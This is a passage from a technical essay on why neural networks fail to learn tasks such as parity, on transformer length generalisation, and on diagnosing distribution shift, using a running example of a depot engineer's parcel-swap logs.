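Take any weights that meet these demands. Each pupil is rejected by at least one hidden unit, so put the pupils rejected by the first unit on team one and the rest, whom the second unit must reject, on team two. The first unit accepts all zeros, so its threshold t is negative, and it rejects a pupil only if that pupil's weight is at most t. If a whole club were on team one, its members' weights would add up to at most t, and the unit would reject the club, which the training set doesn't allow. The same argument applies to team two and the second unit. So any weights that fit the examples give a solution to the puzzle, and it is easy to check that any solution gives weights that fit.

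This result has little bearing on ordinary training. The theorem rules out a fast method that works on every training set, including those that encode puzzles about clubs, but collections of photographs or text presumably don't encode such puzzles. It also fixes the network at three units. With one hidden unit per training example, suitable weights are easy to find. Engineers routinely use networks far larger than the task requires, and they accept a low loss instead of a perfect fit. To find out whether gradient descent will fail on a particular task, one has to examine the gradient for that task.

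### Parity and the missing signal

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tested whether training finds the solution to a parity problem. Each string of d bits is labelled by whether a secret subset of its bits, chosen at random and then fixed, contains an odd or even number of ones. The network was trained on random strings and their labels. It had one hidden layer of 10d units, more than enough to represent every such parity. Its accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d increased, and at around 30 bits it never did better than chance.

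The explanation takes a few lines of algebra. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the correct label (+1 or −1) and ∇p(x) the direction in which a change of weights raises the output fastest. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is

E[p(x)∇p(x)] − E[h(x)∇p(x)]

where E is the average over all inputs. The first term is the same whatever the secret subset is, so only the second can reveal anything about it. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, which makes them uncorrelated. No fixed quantity can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions at once. The squared correlations of ∇p with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most G², the average squared length of ∇p. Averaged over the possible secrets, the variance of the gradient is therefore at most

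G² / 2ᵈ

With 10 bits there are 1,024 possible parities, so the length of the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically at most about 3% of G (1/√1,024). With 30 bits there are about 1.07 billion parities, and this limit drops to 0.003%. In practice, training estimates the gradient from a random batch of B examples, which adds noise of roughly G/√B. For the signal to stand out from the noise, a batch would need around a thousand examples at 10 bits and a billion at 30.

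The exponent is the input length because every subset of the bits is possible. If the learner could assume that only two of 30 bits matter, there would be only 435 candidates, and the signal would be much stronger. Network size appears only through G, so extra layers don't help by themselves.

The training examples contain enough information to find the secret subset. Kim and Suzuki (2024) point out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset from a number of examples proportional to d. Each example is one equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and the unknowns represent which bits belong to the subset. At 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the subset with a probability above 99.9%. However, gradient descent has no way to extract the answer from an average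 over examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also cite a proof that gradient-based methods need exponentially many steps here, but it assumes that each gradient has a tiny error. Kim and Suzuki note that the proof only works if those errors are chosen adversarially. They also cite a result that networks trained on individual examples can in principle learn parity in polynomial time. So the bound is strong evidence about ordinary training, but it doesn't rule out every gradient-based procedure.

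### Solutions that a small change destroys

If the target is always the parity of all the bits, there is no secret, so the argument above does not apply. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a suitable recurrent network, which reads the bits one at a time, can solve this version. Transformers still struggle with it, which Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain by the shape of the loss around a solution.

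Their measure of sharpness is how much a transformer's output changes after a small random change to its weights. Write T(x; θ) for the output with weights θ, and average

(T(x; θ + Δ) − T(x; θ))²

over random inputs x and random changes Δ of a fixed small size. For a transformer that answers +1 or −1 and is wide enough for its depth, they prove that as inputs get longer this average is at least s/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with width. Here n is the input length and s the average sensitivity, as in the proof that one layer can't compute parity. This holds however small the changes are, provided the inputs are long enough.

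For parity, s equals n, so the bound is close to 1. A network that always answered 0, halfway between the two labels, would also have a squared error of 1. On long inputs, a tiny nudge in a random direction can therefore make a perfect parity network about as useless as one that ignores its input. For majority (whether at least half the bits are ones), s grows only like √n, and the bound shrinks toward zero.

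This happens because each bit has an influence of only about 1/n, so layer normalisation has to amplify tiny differences enormously, and slight changes in the weights disrupt the amplification. Chiang and Cholak had already noticed that their hand-built parity network was fragile in this way, and that training didn't find it. Hahn and Rofin show that no other weights would avoid the problem. Their proof also implies that random weights almost never produce a highly sensitive function, so training starts far from any solution.

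Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority and two simpler functions, at lengths from 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity and stayed orders of magnitude lower for the others. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss dropped to zero. That fits the theory, but it also shows that training can sometimes reach a sharp minimum. We can't tell from the 39 successes how often it does, because Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that failed. The theorem is about very long inputs and the loss around a solution, and they acknowledge that it doesn't describe the path training takes. It also covers only transformers in which every position can draw on every other, whereas language models process text from left to right.

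The failures described so far all show up as a loss that won't go down, but their causes differ. Bai and colleagues' multiplier got stuck in a local optimum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute their failures to gradients that carried too little information, and say explicitly that local optima were not the problem. Hahn and Rofin describe solutions that are hard for training to find.

### Labels for the intermediate steps

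Training on the intermediate steps as well as the answer helps with several of these obstacles. Kim and Suzuki split the parity of a secret subset of k bits into a tree. The lowest level combines the bits in pairs, and each higher level combines the results below it in pairs, up to the final answer. Their one-layer transformer outputs these results one after another, as a simple chain of thought, and the loss includes the error at every step.

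Each step is now much easier to learn because the network only has to find which two earlier values to combine. For the correct pair, the product of both values and the label is 1 in every example. For a wrong pair, the product is +1 or −1 at random, so its average over 100,000 examples is around 0.003 in size. With 64 input bits, the first level has 2,016 possible pairs, whereas a learner that sees only final answers has to choose among about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets, even if it knows that 32 bits matter. Kim and Suzuki prove that their network can learn every pair in a single gradient step, given somewhat more than d² examples and teacher forcing, which means supplying the correct earlier values at each step during training.

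They tested this on 64-bit strings with 100,000 examples, using four methods to train essentially the same small network. With 32 relevant bits, the results were:

| Training method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | No progress, and using several layers did not help |
| Intermediate labels, network builds on its own earlier outputs | Got many steps right, then became unstable, and never predicted the answer better than guessing |
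| Intermediate labels with teacher forcing | Solved the task |
| Intermediate labels with a check on earlier steps | Solved the task, one level of the tree at a time |

Intermediate labels were not enough by themselves, because an early mistake spoils every step that depends on it. The network needs some protection from its own errors while it learns. The check in the last row provided it by blanking out later steps until the earlier ones produced useful values.

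The network has a good deal built in, since its feed-forward part can already multiply two bits and its attention depends only on position. A more basic concern is that nobody can write the intermediate labels without knowing the secret subset, so the labels carry extra information that could make the comparison unfair. But the 100,000 final answers are already far more than enough to determine the subset, so the labels help by providing a useful gradient.

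Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several small pictures of sloping lines and asked whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. When trained only on the final answer, the network learned the task with one or two pictures but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. When the training also included the slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough.

For the parity of all the bits, the natural intermediate step is the running parity after each bit. Each step depends on only two values, the previous parity and the next bit, so its sensitivity no longer grows with the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin found that the loss around solutions that use these steps stayed fairly flat for strings of about 300 bits.

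A transformer with chain of thought can compute more than it can reliably learn through training. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) cites a theorem that, in one idealised model of learning, if such a transformer has to generalise to every length, it can learn only problems within TC0.

### Seven theories against trained transformers

Altabaa and colleagues, whose parity result came up earlier, made the most systematic comparison of theory and training. They worked out whether each of 19 tasks should be easy or hard under each of seven theories of what transformers can do. The tasks range from checking whether all bits are ones to finding paths through a network of one-way links. Where the literature had no prediction, they proved one.

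They ran three experiments:

1. **Learning at a fixed size.** They trained a four-layer transformer on inputs of one size, from 8 up to 256, and tested it on new inputs of the same size. They used between 256 and 65,536 distinct examples and five random seeds, which set the starting weights and the training data.
2. **Longer inputs.** They trained on sizes up to 32 and tested up to 256, with three sizes of network and nine ways of encoding position.
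3. **Pretrained language models.** They gave five commercial models the tasks as text, with reasoning switched off and sizes up to 128.

A task counted as easy if the best result at the largest size reached 90%, on a scale where guessing scores 0%. One successful seed was enough, so "hard" means every attempt fell short.

| Theory | What it allows a transformer to do | Fixed size | Longer inputs | Language models |
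|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Look up single earlier positions, without counting in cycles | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | Run a shallow circuit without threshold gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | Run a shallow circuit with threshold gates | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Count earlier positions that meet a condition | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | Exchange messages between positions in a few rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
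| BAPO | Pass a limited amount of information from earlier to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Learn functions whose sensitivity grows slowly | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

Each entry is the number of correct predictions. Sensitivity, Hahn and Rofin's theory, applies to fewer tasks than the other six theories and is the only one about learning. The others concern what weights can compute.

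Predictions that a task is hard were right more often than predictions that a task is easy. In the first experiment, they were right in 34 of 40 cases (85%), compared with 47 of 83 (57%) for predictions of "easy". Part of this gap exists because 11 of the 19 tasks were hard. A rule that called every task hard would score 11 of 19, which beats TC0 and MPC. On the language models it would score 15 of 17 and beat every theory in the table. Still, the gap is what one would expect if training often misses solutions that exist. For TC0 in particular, "easy" only means that the theory doesn't rule the task out.

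A theory can also correctly predict a failure for the wrong reason. All six theories that apply to finding paths predict that it is hard, and the small transformers did fail at it. But they failed even on graphs with 8 nodes, and a limit on solving the task for inputs of every size explains very little about failures on graphs that small.

Parity is the clearest case. At 8 bits, with 65,536 training examples, the five runs got between 49.7% and 59.1% of a sample of their own training examples right. Guessing would get 50%. Only 256 strings of 8 bits exist, so before blaming the training procedure one should check that the data contained them. Altabaa and colleagues drew each bit at random with equal chances of 0 and 1, so each string should appear about 256 times, and the chance that even one is missing is negligible. (With only 256 examples, about 37% of the strings would be missing, and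 the diagnosis would be much less clear.)

An expressive limit can't explain this failure either, because one attention head can average the 8 bits and a small feed-forward network can convert the nine possible averages into odd or even. That leaves optimisation as the explanation. This conclusion applies to this training procedure, which stopped after 2,048 steps. Hahn and Rofin fitted parity at 25 bits with a different kind of transformer and different settings, though nobody has tested which of the differences matters.

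Two other tasks showed different problems. In one, edge existence, the network takes a list of links in a graph as input and outputs whether a particular link is in it. The transformers failed to learn this from final answers alone. When every link in the list also carried a label indicating whether it was the right one, they solved the task at every size except 128, where the best seed reached 87%. But this version also moved the question from the end of the input to the beginning, so a network processing the input from left to right could compare each link with the question as it arrived. To separate the two effects, someone would have to move the question without adding the labels.

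Binary addition worked only for short numbers. For longer numbers, the results varied widely between seeds and improved with more data, which Altabaa and colleagues interpret as a problem of learning. Majority is the opposite case. It is hard according to three of the theories because they assume hard attention, but the small transformers learned it and generalized to longer inputs.

The language models did much worse on majority. Without reasoning, they solved only two kinds of task at the full length, checking whether all bits are ones and whether an edge exists. With medium reasoning, GPT-5, one of the five models, solved most of the tasks up to size 128, but it still failed at binary addition, tracking nested brackets and checking whether three given positions all hold ones. The test itself may have caused some of these failures. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the answer format caused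 the trouble with brackets, and between 3% and 25% of the answers on addition ran out of tokens and counted as wrong. Excluding those answers would raise the accuracy at some sizes by up to 58 percentage points, but GPT-5 would still fail addition overall.

### Telling optimisation failure from too little data

Optimisation failure and too little data need different remedies. If the network fits its training examples but fails on new ones, more data is the obvious thing to try. If it can't fit the examples it has, adding more probably won't help. For parity, adding more may even hurt, since the limits Kim and Suzuki prove for learning from final answers get stronger as the number of examples grows.

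| Observation | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Poor accuracy on the training examples | Optimisation failure or an expressive limit |
| Good accuracy on the training examples, poor accuracy on new ones | Too little data |
| Some seeds succeed and others fail | Optimisation failure, and no expressive limit at this size |
| More distinct examples help, with the number of steps unchanged | Too little data |
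| Labels for intermediate steps help | Usually optimisation failure |
| Training succeeds from a start near a known solution, but not from random weights | Optimisation failure |

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. In Altabaa and colleagues' study, each seed also had its own training examples, so a poor result on one seed may have been due to the data rather than the starting weights. Keeping the data fixed and changing only the starting weights would separate the two effects. More data also often comes with more training steps, which makes it hard to tell which one improved the results. Altabaa and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every run the same number of steps, so runs with smaller training sets made more passes over the same examples.

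When someone has built a solution by hand, the most direct test is to start training near it. An engineer adds a little noise to the working weights, trains from there and sees whether the network recovers. Repeating this with more noise each time shows how far from the solution a run can start and still find it. On Hahn and Rofin's account, that distance should shrink for parity as the strings get longer. Bai and colleagues gradually remove written-out steps, which works in a similar way because the weights are already near a good solution by the time only the question and answer are left.

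The depot's engineer can run most of these tests by training a small transformer on simulated logs, which are easy to generate. Suppose the trained model gets the final arrangement right in 1% of its training logs, barely better than the 0.8% expected from guessing among 120 arrangements. Instead of generating more logs, the engineer should add labels for the arrangement after each group of swaps and train again. If accuracy then rises to 99% on the training logs but reaches only 60% on new simulated logs, more logs are worth generating. The results may not carry over to the commercial model, because small transformers and pretrained models often failed on different tasks in Altabaa and colleagues' study. Fine-tuning the commercial model on the same logs, if its supplier allows it, would be a better test. If the fine-tuned model handles new simulated logs well but still gets the depot's real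 ones wrong, the engineer should compare the two sets of logs.

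## Checking whether the inputs differ from the training data

The depot's simulated logs are probably tidier than its real ones, where staff abbreviate locker names and correct entries later. If accuracy is lower on the real logs, distribution shift is an obvious possible cause, but the real logs may simply be harder. Data can also change in several ways that need different remedies.

### Three ways the data can change

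Sometimes the inputs, x, change while their relation to the correct answers, y, stays the same. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that learned to classify fish from video of the Mediterranean and then has to do so in the Indian Ocean, where related fish can look quite different.

Sometimes the proportions of the classes change, while the inputs within each class look the same as before. Suppose a medical classifier detects 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. If half the patients are sick, 90% of its alarms are correct. If 1% are sick, only about 8% of its alarms are correct, although it still classifies 90% of all patients correctly. The clinic can correct for this by raising the alarm threshold, without needing a new network.

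The correct answer for the same input can also change. On a British invoice 03/04/2026 means 3 April, and on an American one it means 4 March. Training a network on more British invoices won't help it read American dates.

Real shifts often combine all three.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much damage a shift can do. Their theorem covers yes-or-no classifiers. Let S be the source (where the training data came from), T the target (where the classifier is used), and h any classifier in the model class H. Then

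ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error rate on the target, and ε_S(h) is the error rate on the source. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs. The best joint predictor is the classifier in H with the smallest total of source error and target error, and λ is that total.

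The bound follows from adding up three facts. On the target, h can only be wrong where the best joint predictor is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½d higher than on the source. On the source, they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose a spam filter flags any email with at least t links. It learns t from work email, and its owner then uses it on personal email.

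| Links | Share of work email | Share of personal email | Spam at work | Spam at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | None | None |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | None | None |
| 2 | 10% | 30% | All | One third |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | All | All |

Training picks t = 2, which makes no mistakes on work email. At home it wrongly flags two thirds of the emails with two links, an error rate of 20%. The bound has these parts:

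- The source error is 0.
- The rules "flag from two links" and "never flag" disagree on 20% of work email and 50% of personal email. No other pair has a larger gap, so ½d is 30 points.
- The rule t = 2 has errors of 0% and 20%, and t = 3 has 10% and 10%. No rule has a lower total, so λ is 20 points.

The bound is therefore 50%, which is true but useless, since flipping a coin would also achieve 50%. Changing one thing at a time shows what the last two terms measure.

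| What changes | ½d | λ | Bound | Actual error at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of emails | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Only which emails are spam | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Both | 30% | 20% | 50% | 20% |

The divergence can be estimated without labelling any data. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it does, the further apart they are. But λ depends on the correct answers in the target, so Redko and colleagues mark it as a term that cannot be estimated. Unlabelled data can therefore suggest that something has changed, but it can't rule out a change in the relation between inputs and answers.

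Estimating the divergence from a sample adds another term to the bound, which grows with the complexity of the model class. For the one-threshold spam filter, with 10,000 emails from each mailbox and 95% confidence, this term is 19 percentage points. For a large neural network it would be far larger. A larger model class also contains more pairs of classifiers that might disagree, so it can increase ½d even as it lowers λ. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying what to check than for predicting the error.

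### Image classifiers on new photographs

In practice, accuracy on shifted data is often much more predictable than the bound suggests. The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to collect 10,000 new test photographs from the same website. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new photographs, by roughly 10 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

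Chance could explain a difference of about one point. The newest models tended to lose slightly less accuracy than older ones, and each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. If the drop had come from researchers spending years tuning models to score well on the old test, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidates, the models recovered almost exactly their original scores. They had tried to avoid a shift but produced one anyway, and it lowered accuracy by about as much as the field had raised it in five years.

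*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and several other shifts. In many cases, when models' accuracy on the shifted data was plotted against their ordinary accuracy, with both axes rescaled, the points lay close to a straight line. For the new ImageNet photographs, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training moved a model along the line but not off it. Critics of an architecture can therefore check its results against the line. If its accuracy on the shifted data is poor but lies on the same line as other models' accuracy, the shift is not a special weakness of that architecture.

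The linear trend between ordinary accuracy and accuracy after a shift doesn't always appear. Models that classified breast tissue images with 95% accuracy at hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on images from another hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the trend, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift.

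D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, offer an explanation for this kind of spread. Many different networks can fit the training data and do equally well on held-out data. Which one training produces depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to favor some solutions over others, and can depend even on the random seed. In experiments on vision, medical and language systems, networks that differed only in arbitrary choices like the seed had similar held-out scores but behaved differently in stress tests.

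A network can fail on new inputs because its training data contain a misleading cue, or because the data fit several solutions that behave differently on those inputs. As an example of the first, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots, and any network trained on those photographs would tend to do the same. Retraining with several seeds helps to tell the two causes apart. If every copy fails in the same way, the data probably contain a misleading cue and need changing. If the copies differ, the data allowed more than one solution, and picking the copy that does best on a suitable stress test may be enough.

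In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's test photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. With the new labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2% for models that had learned from ImageNet's own labels, but by 5–6% for language models that accept images. The new scoring accepts any correct label when a photograph shows several objects, but this leniency applies to both groups. The first group had probably learned ImageNet's labelling habits as well as its objects. If so, the language models' vision looked worse partly because the relation between images and labels had changed. According to Volkov and colleagues, the errors carry over into the robustness tests built on ImageNet, so the labels in those tests should be checked before a low score is attributed to the model.

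The kind of error can also change more than the error rate. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested small vision models against patches, which are patterns designed to mislead them, and then repeated the test on Waymo images that weren't used to design the patches. For the model InternVL3-2B, the attack's success rate fell from 57.7% to 35.4%. On the original images, nearly all the failures were omissions, where the model found no object. The rest of the system can detect those, but on the new images they accounted for only 4.6 points. Other errors, such as putting the object in the wrong place, rose from about 1% to 31%, which made the model more dangerous to rely on because the rest of the system can't detect them.

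Most benchmarks would miss such changes because, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) points out, they use everyday photographs and generic questions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that large-scale pretraining has generally made language models more robust, but that very long inputs and conversations with many turns still cause problems.

### School mathematics with new names and numbers

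The best-known test of this kind for language models is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Models' scores varied from version to version, and fell more when the numbers changed than when the names did. In a separate test, adding a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as that some of the fruit was smaller than average, reduced accuracy by up to 65%.

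Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. But chance alone would produce some of the variation in scores. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would score between about 83% and 96% across 50 sets of 100 problems, even if names and numbers made no difference. A lower average on the new versions is better evidence, but the model may either be worse at unfamiliar problems or have memorised some of the originals, which would make the old score too high. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a fair test draws them from the same range as the old ones.

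The effect of the irrelevant remarks is harder to explain away, since they leave the arithmetic unchanged. But people who have learned that every number in a school problem matters may also be misled, so people should take the same test. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of their drops in accuracy is weak evidence about models released since. The templates are still useful because anyone can use them to generate new problems and test a current model.

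### Longer inputs than any in training

Distribution shift and the limits of the model class are hard to separate in tests of length generalisation. A log of 400 swaps is unfamiliar to a model trained on logs of up to 200, but it also takes more computation than any training example. Even if some setting of the weights works at every length, training on short logs may produce one that works only on short logs.

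Chain of thought removes the computational limit in principle, since it makes transformers Turing-complete. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a transformer that has seen only short chains can learn to write correct long ones. It assumes an idealised learner that sees every correct chain up to some length and picks a simple transformer that reproduces them all, preferring rules that work the same way at every position. If the vocabulary is finite and the transformer encodes positions in one of the standard ways, this learner is guaranteed to generalise only on problems within TC0, which probably don't include tracking the depot's five lockers.

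Under the theorem, the learner will fail repeatedly if test lengths grow fast enough compared with training lengths, but the theorem doesn't specify the lengths at which it will fail. It also applies to a learner much more idealized than gradient descent. It therefore doesn't show that a network trained on 200 swaps will fail at 400.

When a transformer simulates a Turing machine in the usual way, it has to find the last time the machine wrote to a given cell, and transformers that learn to do this on short chains don't generalise to long ones. Kraus and colleagues modify the method in two ways. They give every cell its own "signpost" token, so the vocabulary grows with the problem, and they have the model record changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and becomes 1, then 0, then 1 again. In a list of values (1, 0, 1), the model has to find the last entry. A list of changes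 contains "0 to 1" twice and "1 to 0" once, so the cell must now be 1, because it has changed to 1 once more than it has changed to 0. The model only has to count, which it can learn to do at any length. With both modifications, the idealised learner can generalise to any computation a Turing machine can carry out.

No real model has an unlimited vocabulary, but Kraus and colleagues note that N/2 signposts are enough for a context window of N tokens.

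They also trained small transformers on chains of thought for inputs up to length 30 and tested them up to 60. On parity, recording changes worked at twice the training length, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. On tracking permutations of five objects, signposts worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results further. These figures come from the best three of seven seeds, so they show what is possible rather than typical. Signposts in the form of ordinary numbers also generally helped three open language models prompted with five worked examples. A simple experiment for the depot would be to number the lockers and record what each one held before and after every swap.

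Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute, in general, how long the training examples have to be, even for transformers with two layers. They work with C-RASP, the simple counting language whose predictions did best in Altabaa and colleagues' comparison. There are only finitely many C-RASP programs up to a given size, and any two that compute different functions give different outputs on some input. So there is always a length at which the training data would settle which program is right. But an algorithm that computed this length could also be used to determine whether a given program accepts any input at all. Since a C-RASP program can check whether the numbers of different letters in a string solve an equation such as x × y = z, the algorithm could then be used to decide whether any system of such equations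 has whole-number solutions. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no method can do this.

Yang and colleagues give a bound on how long the training examples must be when precision is fixed, as it is on real hardware. Examples whose length is exponential in the size of the program are always enough, and in the worst case at least one example that long is necessary. The worst case may be rare. Fairly short examples are enough, for instance, to learn which of two letters is more common in a string. Adding parameters doesn't reliably make up for short examples. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which models with between 50 million and 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but failed with 20 digits. Models trained on 30 digits could handle 60.

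Guarantees of this kind can also be too weak to predict experiments. C-RASP can express the parity of strings that contain at most 50 ones, so transformers should eventually generalise to longer strings of this kind, but in experiments they don't. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the number of examples needed. Their upper bound on that number grows exponentially with the permitted number of ones for this task, but only polynomially with k for checking whether a string has more than k ones. Upper bounds don't prove that parity needs so many examples, but transformers did generalise much better on the tasks with small bounds.

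### Marcus's thesis in a form one can test

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks fail outside their training distribution. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy even binary numbers, whose last digit is always 0. A person shown these examples would copy 1111 as 1111, but the network tended to answer 1110. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights from an input that is always 0 never change, and the network learns to output 0 as the last digit. This explanation applies to networks with separate weights for each position. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it can learn to copy a digit in one place and do the same in another.

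To test the general thesis, one has to specify which networks it covers, how the new inputs differ from the training data, and how large a drop in performance counts as failure. In its strongest form, the thesis is that no network trained by gradient descent can apply a rule beyond its training cases. Wei's small multiplier is a counterexample because it worked on inputs far longer than those it was trained on, though it was given a lot of help.

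Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, used a more ordinary network, a two-layer transformer, to predict a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, and Gray never showed the network the correct output for one of them. If the hidden pattern is 111, for example, the correct output is 1, but the three most similar patterns (110, 101 and 011) all have output 0. Any method that predicts from similarity will therefore get the hidden case wrong, and the standard methods that Gray tried scored 0% on it.

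The transformer succeeded in 8 of 80 runs. After longer training on patterns it had initially failed to learn, it succeeded in 47 of 60. With a rule based on five cells, where 8 of the 32 patterns were hidden, all ten runs succeeded because the network had to predict several steps in a row. A wrong guess for a hidden pattern made later predictions wrong, and the network got feedback on those. When it predicted only one step at a time, no run succeeded.

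This refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples. It is weaker evidence against Marcus, because the hidden pattern still appeared in the training inputs, and its output, though never shown directly, can be worked out from two steps of data. Gray accepts that transformers fail on sequences longer than those they were trained on, but attributes this to a limitation specific to length.

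A more modest form of the thesis is that standard networks with standard training usually lose a lot of accuracy on inputs that differ from the training data in a specified way, where a person who had learned the rule would not. The evidence for this is much better. It includes the models that could add 15 digits but not 20, the ordinary chains of thought that failed on longer parity problems, and probably the tissue classifiers that did no better than chance at a new hospital. The best evidence against it is that better models usually also do better after a shift, and that a change as small as writing down the steps differently can fix some failures. So the strong form of Marcus's thesis is false, but the modest form is a good default when the network's training data is known.

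### When the training data are secret

Because companies keep their training data secret, the thesis is too easy to defend. A critic can explain any failure by saying that the problem lay outside the model's training distribution, and any success by saying that something similar must have been in the data. Defenders can likewise blame any failure on unusual inputs and say that more data would fix it. Neither side's claim can be tested until someone decides what counts as "outside" without looking at the results.

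One way around this is to draw problems from a set too large for any training data to cover. A developer could include every pair of 4-digit numbers, but there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a random pair of that length is almost certainly new to the model. That rules out memorising the answer, but it isn't necessarily a distribution shift, because the training data may contain many other 20-digit sums. Questions written after the model's training ended have the same limitation.

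To study shift itself, researchers need to control the training data or at least know what is in it. They can train small networks from scratch, as Gray did, or use one of the few large models whose developers publish the data. They can also fine-tune a commercial model on a skill that is unlikely to be in its data, such as arithmetic with invented symbols, and then change the inputs in a way they specified beforehand. Training small networks gives the clearest results, but those results may not hold for large models.

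### From simulated logs to real ones

The depot's engineer has an easier task, because they know what the fine-tuning data are even if they don't know the original training data. Suppose the fine-tuned model gets 97% of 200 held-out simulated logs right but only 70% of 200 real ones. The 27-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it isn't due to chance.

The engineer should then hold the model fixed, including its version, prompt, tools and reasoning setting, and change one feature of the inputs at a time. D'Amour and colleagues call these contrastive tests. For example, someone rewrites the same 200 real logs in the simulator's tidy format, without changing any swaps, and accuracy rises to 93%. The format then accounts for 23 of the 27 points, and the other 4 could be chance. The engineer should also run the test in the other direction, by adding abbreviations and corrections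 to simulated logs. If accuracy on those falls to about 70%, the two tests agree. If accuracy hardly changes, rewriting the real logs probably fixed something else, such as an ambiguity that the person rewriting them resolved without noticing.

Sorting the real logs by length is another quick check. If the model handles logs with up to 200 swaps and fails only on longer ones, the problem is length, and tidier formatting won't solve it. Someone should also verify the recorded answers for a sample of the failures. If staff sometimes moved a parcel without writing it down, no model can work out where it went.

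The last test is to see whether a few examples from the target repair the failure. The engineer adds 50 of the real logs, with checked answers, to the fine-tuning data and tests the model on the other 150. Among 100,000 simulated logs, 50 real ones would have almost no influence, so they need extra weight. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises

α × (error on target examples) + (1 − α) × (error on source examples)

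With α = ½, each real log counts 2,000 times as much as a simulated one. A higher α reduces the effect of the difference between the domains but makes the result depend more on a small sample. In Ben-David and colleagues' experiments on sentiment classification, well-chosen intermediate weights did better than using only source data, only target data, or all examples weighted equally.

If accuracy on the remaining real logs rises from 70% to 92%, the model could already do the task and mainly needed to learn what the depot's logs look like. That is strong evidence for shift and against a limit of the architecture. If accuracy stays at 70%, the diagnosis is less clear because 50 examples may be too few, so the engineer can try 500 before looking for another cause. If the remaining errors fall on different logs each time the engineer repeats the test, unfamiliar inputs are probably not the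 whole explanation, and the engineer can next measure how much the model's answers vary from run to run.

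## Measuring how reliably a deployed system works

After fine-tuning, the depot's model gets about 92% of the real logs right. The model was run only once on each log, so the engineer doesn't know whether it would get the same log right on another run. Anyone who relies on the answers also needs to know how small changes affect them, whether the model can flag answers that are likely to be wrong, and how much damage a wrong answer does.

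### Two systems with the same accuracy

As the invoice example showed, an erratic system and a consistent one can have the same average accuracy. Suppose the engineer tests one system of each kind, both 90% accurate, by running every log eight times. The erratic system has a 90% chance of success on every run, while the consistent one always fails on the same 10% of logs.

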